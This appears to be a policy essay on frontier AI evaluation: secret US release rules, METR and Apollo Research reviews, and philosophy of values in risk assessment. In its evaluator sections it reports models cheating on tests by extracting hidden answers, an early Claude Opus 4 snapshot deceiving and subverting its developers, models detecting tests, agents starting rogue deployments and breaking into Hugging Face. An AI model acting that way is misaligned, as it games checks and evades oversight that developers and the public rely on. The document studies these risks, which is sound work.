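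The press has reported a few of the framework's terms. Developers can submit closed models, whose weights they keep private, and the government reviews them under agreed security conditions. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models once developers have released them. That leaves out models such as Kimi K3. One lobbyist told Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models because it relies on cooperation before release.

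Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, asked for the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. The organisation says it acted because the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products, and which customers get access, without oversight by Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the two sides reached an agreement about the request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

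The refusal came on 30 October with an index of the records the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July. Another is a May draft of an executive order on AI security, which the government identifies as the record that covers the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are messages, nearly all emails, that told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

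The earliest of those messages is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI announced its limited launch. The index does not name the models, so the message may not be about GPT-5.6. But it shows that officials were approving partners for a covered model five weeks before the framework was final.

To justify secrecy, the government said that disclosing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security" and cited a 2015 law about sharing cybersecurity information. It withheld the messages partly because they drew on companies' confidential customer lists, and it withheld the draft order because of presidential and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in the documents it reviewed.

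Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. A developer that knew the benchmark's tasks could train a model to fail them and so stay below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service would like to know which companies have early access to the strongest hacking tools. But publishing the rules on who decides, how quickly and on what kind of evidence would help an attacker much less. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep their red-teaming tests classified and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether their models fall under review. Outsiders who have not seen the seven pages cannot tell how much of the framework would be dangerous to publish. The government says it could not separate out any part for release.

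### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. He had made the full argument at the think tank in August. He wrote that the steps together gave the president control over the standards that models must meet, who sees models early and when companies may release them, although no single step created a licensing system. He saw the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, which made requests like the one to OpenAI voluntary "in name only".

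Writers with different politics reached the same view earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, described the order in June as a de facto licensing regime for frontier models. The journalist Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, read the GPT-5.6 delay as a sign that Anthropic's case had not been an isolated one.

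The administration can point to the order's disclaimer and to OpenAI's agreement to the request. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but he objects to unchecked discretion. He imagines a government that secretly gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other.

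The licensing label fits the events of June well, since one developer could not sell its models until the government relented and another waited for approval. Whether it fits the August framework depends on the framework's text, which Conner could not read. His unanswered questions include which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had practical importance for UK AISI, which lost access in September. Developers in June faced something like the burden of a licence without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

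### Testers and deciders move closer together

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. By November CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The story also says CAISI no longer publishes its research, three months after the framework that had prompted the pause was completed.

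Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. Both could be right, because a tester close to the president has a better chance of affecting a decision, and its superiors have more reason to care what it finds.

Cairncross has been involved in more stages than any other official named in these events, which shows how far the roles have merged. He helped order the halt on publication, and his office sent the letter refusing to release the framework. The NSA director must consult him about the threshold, and the officials moving from CAISI would report to him.

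One body can both test products and make decisions about them without keeping its results secret. ABC News compares CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars. That agency analyses the results, shares them with the public and also sets safety standards, so carmakers and drivers can check its reasoning against its data.

Kalkar and colleagues argue for leaving conclusions to regulators, courts, insurers and buyers, but their argument depends on these readers receiving the evidence. Since June, CAISI has given them very little, and the officials who do see its results have not had to say whether they used those results. Developers can still fix flaws that CAISI reports to them in confidence. For everyone else, the value of a findings-only mandate depends almost entirely on what the evaluator must publish.

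Allowing CAISI to recommend for or against releases would not solve this by itself, because officials who can withhold test results can also withhold a recommendation. It would help more to establish a right to publish, after security officials have had a chance to remove dangerous details, and to require whoever restricts a model to name the findings behind the restriction. Both are compatible with a classified benchmark. If Fable 5 was restricted because it had crossed a government threshold for hacking, a one-line notice to that effect would have explained the model's disappearance to Anthropic's customers while giving attackers almost no useful information.

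## What do independent evaluators say in practice?

Private evaluators are not accountable to a government minister, but they get most of their information about an unreleased model from its developer, usually under a confidentiality agreement. Even so, METR and Apollo Research have between them published every kind of statement in the invented example except a binding decision.

### METR's first pilots

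METR started as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and in early 2023 it tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Some people thought these tests were audits. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, online by May 2024, METR denied that it had audited either model or provided "meaningful oversight".

METR described the work as informal pilots and research collaborations. Because of non-disclosure agreements, it had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it had found, and nobody formally expected its results to inform a release decision. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, because OpenAI did not let it fine-tune GPT-4 (train the model further for particular tasks) or give it the final version.

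METR has published much more since then. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so METR didn't need permission to test them or publish the results. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free use of their models.

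### From a test score to a risk judgment

In August 2025 METR published an evaluation of GPT-5, which it had tested before release. OpenAI let METR examine the model's reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the traces helped show that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and they exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about facts that METR could not observe directly.

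METR assessed whether GPT-5, or a somewhat better model, could contribute to a catastrophe. It considered whether AI could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, whether a model could obtain the resources to run independently of humans and avoid shutdown, and the risk of sabotage inside the developer. It concluded that further development was unlikely to create the first two dangers if the step was no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5 and involved no risky changes in design.

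METR explained the reasoning behind such a judgment more fully in its November 2025 report on a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. This was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR then projected the trend forward on pessimistic assumptions, which gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It judged that even agents with a 20-hour horizon would be too unreliable to cause either catastrophe, partly because agents do worse on real-world tasks than on tests. Some could solve hour-long programming problems and still make disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

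Only the 2 hours 42 minutes figure is strictly a finding. The rest depends on METR's view of how fast AI will improve and how much ability a catastrophe requires, and on statements from OpenAI that METR assumed were true and did not verify. For example, OpenAI stated that it had not suppressed relevant abilities in the model and knew of no evidence that contradicted METR's results. Financial auditors also collect signed statements from a company's managers, but international auditing standards do not accept them as sufficient evidence on their own.

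OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve both reports before METR could publish them. METR understood informally that the staff would check for confidential information and not change its conclusions, and it reported changing no conclusions in the later report. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It therefore warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

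This method was harder to apply in June 2026, when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a plausible range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

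METR still reached a conclusion about risk. Because of the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, it believed the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. An evaluator under a strict findings-only mandate could have reported only three incompatible numbers. METR's judgment is more useful to a reader who trusts METR, but that judgment rests largely on evidence from outside METR's own test.

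METR published this on 26 June, the day OpenAI announced that it would limit the launch at the government's request. Its summary contains no advice on whether to launch.

### Reviews of a developer's own argument

METR also reviews developers' own risk assessments. In October 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that a model acts against its developers' wishes in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic (2025) described the report as not yet "load-bearing" under its safety policy, because Opus 4 had not crossed the relevant capability threshold.

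METR's job was to judge the argument in Anthropic's sabotage risk report. Anthropic gave it the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests and answers to a version of the assurance checklist. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR rated the reasoning and the evidence for each major claim separately. It reserved the rating "critical" for a problem serious enough to make it disagree with the main conclusion, and gave that rating to none of the claims.

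They agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would have revealed misaligned behaviour, particularly if the model could tell it was being tested. They still judged the risk to be low mainly because of their experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4. The same weakness in the tests would matter more with a stronger model.

METR's review led Anthropic to revise parts of the report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's reasoning traces. Such pressure can make the traces a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. A draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor.

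METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. It wanted to interview employees who had not seen their employer's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. Anthropic reviewed the text under a non-disclosure agreement before publication and made no changes.

The review appeared five months after Opus 4 went on sale, too late to advise on its release. METR instead recommended improvements such as more thorough incident records and more explicit predictions of new models' capabilities.

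In May 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about a model's risk but disagreed with its argument, which a verdict alone would not have shown. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Part of its evidence was a staff survey, and METR (2026) objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that on this evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the release, including its own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

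METR has also advised developers on their tests. Its *Updates* lists an October 2025 summary of METR's recommendations on OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss, an open model, and what OpenAI did in response. Publishing both lets outsiders see whether a developer took the advice, although OpenAI had no general duty to reply.

### One report on four companies

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. It asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

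METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. By September, METR's president, Chris Painter, was testifying to the US Senate about an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

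The conclusions drew on METR's own benchmarks and on incidents that companies had reported to it privately, and relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR also gave weight to the lack of known cases, outside artificial scenarios, in which agents had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, though this is reassuring only if someone would have noticed such a case.

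The danger described in METR's report comes from models that developers are already using internally, so a release recommendation would not address it. METR considers periodic assessments of whole companies more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of single models at launch.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4, and its silence on Opus 4.6

In May 2025, Apollo advised against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, including for internal use. Apollo had tested the snapshot in scenarios where deception would help it pursue a goal, and found that it tried to subvert its developers' intentions more actively than earlier models had. It also sometimes kept up a deception when questioned further.

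Anthropic confirmed that its own staff had seen broadly similar behaviour. It said the cause was that early versions followed harmful instructions too readily, and that further training had largely corrected this. After running its own tests on the final model, Anthropic concluded that it was fit for release. Apollo did not retest the model, so the public never learned whether Apollo would have withdrawn its advice.

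During the sabotage review that autumn, Anthropic allowed a second evaluator, METR, to talk to Apollo about the early snapshot. METR also asked about a deceptive persona that had appeared in early versions and what Anthropic had done about it. METR's later agreement that the sabotage risk was low therefore offers some independent reassurance about the released model, though it came months after the launch.

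It is hard to tell how much Apollo's recommendation achieved, because Anthropic already knew about the problem and might have fixed it anyway. The advice would have been harder to set aside if Apollo had also said what result on the final model would change its mind, and if Anthropic had agreed beforehand to let Apollo rerun the test.

In February 2026, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, Apollo found no flagrant misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo therefore thought the results would reveal little about how the model behaved elsewhere, and that learning more would require substantial further experiments.

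A month later, METR reached a judgment on the same model despite the same difficulty. Its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report was that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Still, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Apollo had no such evidence before the launch. An evaluator advising on release would have been in Apollo's position, and would have needed to be free to answer "we don't know".

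### The four opinions of a financial auditor

Financial auditors give one of four standard opinions on a company's accounts, and investors know roughly what each one means.

| Opinion | What the auditor concludes | Nearest AI example |
|---|---|---|
| **Unqualified** | The accounts are fair in all important respects | METR on Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report: it agreed with the main conclusion and found no critical problem |
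| **Qualified** | The accounts are fair except for a stated error, or except for something the auditor could not check | METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026): it agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might have crossed an early-warning threshold |
| **Adverse** | The accounts as a whole are misleading | None of these reviews |
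| **Disclaimer** | The auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion | Apollo on Claude Opus 4.6 |

The labels would make AI reports easier to compare, and a disclaimer would be especially useful. Without one, a developer can mention that a respected organisation tested its model and let customers assume the tests went well.

METR's May 2026 review does not fit any single row because METR rejected Anthropic's argument but accepted its conclusion, and readers need to know both. Auditors can apply detailed accounting rules that define a fair set of accounts. Nobody has defined a "very low" risk of catastrophe as precisely, so two evaluators could use the phrase for odds that differ by a factor of ten.

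Apollo's advice on the Opus 4 snapshot does not fit in the table either. An auditor who gives an adverse opinion warns investors that they cannot rely on the accounts, but does not tell them to sell their shares. Apollo went further and told Anthropic what to do. The audit model therefore supports evaluators giving a risk judgment or assessing the developer's own risk report, but it offers no precedent for a release recommendation.

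### What developers can remove from a report

Evaluators have good reason to keep some secrets, because developers would not share much with an evaluator that leaked. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

The terms on which METR can publish have changed since 2023, but not always at the same time as its access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could veto publication of their 20 October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, or redact any part of it. They added that Anthropic had redacted nothing and that they had changed none of their conclusions. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal report.

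They had agreed to that review before Anthropic announced a closer arrangement on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic wanted evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk because it could not publish all the relevant information itself. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

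On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assessed how far AI was speeding up research at the company. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR was also free to share its broadest conclusions about risk. However, METR reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster.

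That is the reverse of a findings-only mandate, because the public received the conclusions but not most of the findings. If METR had promised to publish only findings, it would have had little to publish. But its readers also have to take more on trust, since METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence was open to several plausible interpretations. Their best protection was a table in which METR described the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Unlike the American government's secrecy, this arrangement at least lets Anthropic's readers know roughly what is missing and what an outsider concluded from it.

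### What standards and contracts ask evaluators to write

The AEF-1 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. These conditions do not settle whether a report should include a recommendation, since an evaluator with good access and freedom to publish could report only test results or could also advise against a launch.

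In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. They say the auditor needs deep and secure access to non-public information. They also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which run from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. On this scale, METR's 2025 judgments on OpenAI's models would rank low because they relied on statements METR had not verified. If evaluators stated the level, readers could see this without studying the footnotes.

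Anthropic has written its own terms for outside reviewers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, it publishes a risk report every three to six months. An outside reviewer who takes part must address four matters:

- whether the report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning is
- whether the reviewer disagrees with any key claim, and why
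- what Anthropic should do to reduce the risks further

The reviewer must also judge the redactions in the public version, including whether Anthropic's reasons for them are sound, whether they are fairly balanced against the public's interest in transparency, and whether any redacted material bears on the reviewer's disagreements. METR's 2025 review had already followed almost the same plan.

These terms call for a risk judgment and mitigation advice but not a release recommendation, although a reviewer is free to make one. Apart from confidential information, the reviewer may publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. The risk report must explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks, so a reviewer who disputed its conclusion would come close to advising on release.

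The timing makes such advice less likely to matter. Anthropic does not tie its risk reports to launches. It sends a report to the reviewer within a week of giving it to its board, and asks for public comments within 30 days. By then its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision on deployment, may have approved the report. Under the policy, they consider any outside feedback that is available, but they do not have to wait for it or reply to it.

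Anthropic must get outside review of a report in only two situations. The first is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests a review, which may stay private. The second is when the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, and its executives, board or trust decide whether the omissions are that serious. At least 200 employees see the full report and could object if they thought the public version left out too much. Anthropic has invited METR to review several reports without being required to, but an evaluator that depends on invitations may not get one for the report that most needs outside review.

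## Can test results be separated from a judgment about acceptable risk?

A findings-only mandate rests on the assumption that an evaluator can measure a model without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Philosophers of science have argued about this assumption since the 1950s, and American regulators of toxic chemicals have worked with a version of it since the 1980s.

### How sure is sure enough?

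Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot keep ethics out of their reasoning. His argument has five steps:

1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
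5. So scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He was even more curious whether they had ever asked themselves how sure they needed to be.

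The hypothetical evaluator from the opening example faces this problem when it compares a score with the developer's threshold of half the tasks. Suppose it reports a crossing whenever a model completes at least 15 of the 30 tasks. It would then correctly report a crossing about 90 per cent of the time for a model with a true success rate of 60 per cent, but it would also raise a false alarm about 18 per cent of the time for a model with a true rate of 40 per cent.

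A more cautious evaluator might wait until the whole range of plausible values is above one half, which takes 21 successes. It would almost never raise a false alarm over the 40 per cent model, but it would fail to report the 60 per cent model about 82 per cent of the time. The evaluator can calculate how often each rule goes wrong, but choosing between them requires a judgment about whether delaying a harmless product is worse than missing a dangerous one. Adding more tasks would make both errors rarer, but would take time and money.

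### Report the probability and leave the choice to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, took Rudner's argument as a reason for scientists to report how probable each hypothesis is, given the evidence, instead of accepting or rejecting it.

One of his examples was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain active virus. A doctor who wants to inoculate children needs to be much surer that the batch is safe than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys. A laboratory that declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve this, because the vet would throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the laboratory instead reports the probability that the batch is safe, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against what they stand to lose.

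An evaluator's report can have just as many users. A developer might use it to choose between selling access to a model and publishing its weights, and a hospital might use it to decide whether to buy the model.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists should only report probabilities. He wrote that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and must have judged the evidence strong enough to accept it. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view. That view also needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, and Jeffrey acknowledged that these difficulties might be fatal.

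This difficulty is especially acute for evaluators of frontier models. No accepted method converts a score of 18 out of 30 into a probability of catastrophe, so METR describes risk with phrases such as "very low" instead. Jeffrey's division of labour would therefore require evaluators to supply a probability that they are poorly equipped to estimate.

Jeffrey also discussed the statistician Abraham Wald's rule for making decisions when the probabilities are unknown. The rule is to choose the option whose greatest possible risk is smallest. It would nearly always favour withholding frontier models, because the worst result of a release is a catastrophe, while the worst result of waiting is usually a lost benefit. Jeffrey thought the rule too pessimistic as a general policy. He accepted that some situations call for maximum caution, but said nobody had explained which ones.

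### How one estimate can support opposite decisions

When people do have probabilities, they can use what Jeffrey called the Bayes criterion. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

For a release decision, let p be the probability that releasing the model causes a catastrophe, H the cost of that catastrophe, and B the benefit of the release. The expected harm is p × H, and the criterion favours release if

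p × H < B

Dividing both sides by H gives a critical probability of B/H. The developer should release the model if p is below it.

Suppose releasing a model would bring $2 billion in benefits. The critical probability, above which the expected harm exceeds the benefit, is 0.4 per cent if a catastrophe would cost $500 billion and 2 per cent if it would cost $100 billion. If the evaluator estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 1 per cent, that is a reason to withhold the model at the higher cost but to release it at the lower one.

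Two people could agree on everything the evaluator measured and still disagree about the release, because they weigh lost lives or harm to people in other countries differently. They might also disagree about how much worse an irreversible disaster is than a series of smaller losses. An evaluator that recommends for or against release has to answer these questions itself or adopt someone else's answers.

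The evaluator will also be uncertain about p. Suppose it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that p is 0.1 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance that its tests missed something and p is 4.6 per cent. The expected harm depends on the average of the two values, weighted by how likely each is, which is 1 per cent. An evaluator that reported only the most likely value would mislead a decision-maker who assumed a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, because at that cost a p of 0.1 per cent would justify release and a p of 1 per cent would not.

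Developers also have more than two options. Suppose that adding safeguards would cut p from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but would reduce the benefit from $2 billion to $1.5 billion because they also block some legitimate customers. The expected net benefits are then as follows:

| Option | If a catastrophe costs $100 billion | If a catastrophe costs $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| **Release without safeguards** | $1.0 billion | −$3.0 billion |
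| **Release with safeguards** | $1.3 billion | $0.5 billion |
| **Withhold** | $0 | $0 |

Release with safeguards is now the best option at either cost. With these figures, it is best for anyone who puts the cost of a catastrophe between $62.5 billion and $750 billion. The evaluator could estimate how much the safeguards reduce p, without choosing a value for H, and so help people with very different values agree on a decision.

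### The choices that come before the number

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, objected to leaving users of the science to weigh the consequences of error, because scientists make value judgments long before they have a final result. Inductive risk, a term from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Douglas found the same kind of risk in choosing a method, classifying the evidence and interpreting the results. A decision-maker who sees only the final result cannot reconsider those choices.

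Her examples came from research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that had received dioxin for two years. Pathologists counted the liver tumours on the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and got different totals each time. The paper industry requested the 1990 count, and the seven experts who did it disagreed so much that they settled the classifications by majority vote. Dioxin looked more dangerous when pathologists classified more of the doubtful growths as cancerous. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 count.

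METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose three very different time horizons came from three ways of classifying the model's cheating.

Evaluators make other choices of this kind before and during testing. They must decide which harms to test for, and time spent testing for hacking can't be spent testing whether a model can help someone design a pathogen. According to Douglas, philosophers widely accept that values guide the choice of what to study. So even a report that gives only findings reflects someone's view of which dangers matter most.

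Evaluators must also decide how hard to try to draw out a capability. They may miss a real danger if they stop too early, but spending months building special tools may delay a launch over an ability that hardly any real user could draw out. How far to go depends on which mistake would be worse and which users the evaluator is worried about.

Setting a capability threshold involves a judgment about acceptable risk. A developer that requires stronger safeguards once a model completes half of a set of hacking tasks is using the score as a proxy for danger. Choosing one half rather than one quarter or three quarters implies a view of how much danger is tolerable, even if nobody wrote down values for B and H.

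The decision to stop testing also depends on how much a catastrophe would cost. Suppose the evaluator who thinks p is probably 0.1 per cent but might be 4.6 per cent could run one more test to settle which value is right, and that safeguards are not an option. If a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, the test is worth up to $1.2 billion, because the developer would otherwise withhold a model that is probably worth releasing. If a catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the test is worth only about $0.5 billion. If the test delayed the launch at a cost of $1 billion, the evaluator should therefore run it in the first case but not in the second.

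Finally, evaluators must decide how to report a test that finds no danger. The Dow study gave each dose of dioxin to 50 female rats, too few to detect one extra cancer per hundred rats. As Douglas explains, a dose that appeared harmless might have done too little harm for the study to detect. Countries that assumed dioxin had a safe threshold set limits about 100 times higher than those set by countries that did not, such as the United States.

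A model that fails at an attack 30 times out of 30 could still have a true success rate of nearly 10 per cent. Suppose the true rate were 1 per cent and the attempts were independent. There would be about a three in four chance that all 30 attempts failed, but a criminal who made 300 attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. "We found no evidence that the model can do this" would accurately summarise the 30 failures, but it would reassure many readers more than it should.

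Douglas held that wanting a hypothesis to be true is still no evidence for it, and that values have little influence when there is almost no chance of error. If the model completed 18 of the 30 tasks, the score is 18 however the evaluator feels about it. But the evaluator's values affect which 30 tasks it chose, how it ran them and what it inferred from the score.

### Can careful wording take the values out?

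*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argued for the separation on democratic grounds. Betz held that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, rather than a few experts who build their own values into the science. He granted that giving a plain answer to an uncertain question requires a choice that the evidence does not settle, but he denied that scientists must give plain answers.

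Scientists can report a range instead of a single figure, or show how the result changes when they vary the method. They can also state what follows from an assumption without endorsing it. Betz imagined a "frank scientist" who tells politicians what each policy might lead to and what she can rule out, and leaves them to decide how cautious to be. His real example was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose guidance for authors distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from a poorly understood process to a full probability distribution, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each.

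In a later book, Douglas objected that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so a scientist still has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replied that scientists can keep weakening a statement until it is as secure as the facts that decision-makers already rely on, such as that plutonium is toxic or that coal burns.

Evaluators can use much of this advice. METR in effect followed it when it published all three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The hypothetical evaluator could likewise report that its model has crossed the threshold if 15 successes are enough, but not if the developer requires 21. Readers would then see that the answer depends on the rule, and the evaluator would not have to choose one.

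But a statement becomes less useful as it gets weaker. "This model might contribute to a catastrophe" is safe to write about almost any frontier model, so it would not help anyone decide whether to release one. Careful wording also cannot supply the results of tests that the evaluator did not run. An evaluator can disclose that it spent only a week on elicitation, but readers cannot tell from this what a second week would have shown. Betz conceded that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, and he defended value freedom as an ideal to approach.

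Critics doubt that even the IPCC has escaped the problem. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that the panel still has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An evaluator faces this when choosing between "low" and "very low" risk, because both might fit what it believes but "low" would cause more alarm. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, add that some trade-offs in research cannot be resolved by any formal method. How to divide two weeks of testing between hacking and biology is probably one of them.

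### Three attempts to organise the separation

American regulators faced these problems in practice. After bitter disputes over substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde, Congress asked for a study of whether agencies should separate scientific assessment from regulation. The National Research Council published the study as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983). The Council is the operating arm of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science.

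The Council's committee distinguished risk assessment, which estimates how a hazard affects health, from risk management, which combines that estimate with economic, political and engineering considerations to choose a response. It wanted agencies to keep a clear conceptual distinction between the two but advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation. It had found no clear advantage in any one structure and expected a separate body to be less responsive to regulators' needs. It also thought the basic problem was a shortage of data, which reorganisation would not fix.

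This finding applies only partly to frontier AI. The committee compared public agencies, none of which sold the chemicals they assessed. A developer that assesses its own model earns money from releasing it, so the case for an outside evaluator is stronger than the case for splitting an agency in two.

The committee also recognised, 17 years before Douglas's paper, that assessment involves more than facts. Scientists have to fill gaps in the evidence, for example by estimating the effects of low doses from the effects of high ones, and may make policy choices in doing so. The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy". It recommended that agencies adopt common guidelines in advance for filling such gaps, with exceptions when unusual evidence justified them. D. Warner North, a committee member, explained in the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the committee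 also wanted agencies to publish written assessments before making their decisions, and to have outside scientists review the assessments.

AI evaluators could adopt similar guidelines before testing, specifying how much effort to spend on elicitation, how to count cheating, and whether 15 or 21 successes count as crossing the threshold. These guidelines would still contain value judgments, but evaluators could not quietly change them after seeing which developer would suffer.

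In 1996 the Council revised its account in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk*. Agencies had been treating the final description of a risk as a summary of finished science, a view the report called "seriously deficient". It said the work should start from the decision people had to make, and that those affected should help choose the questions.

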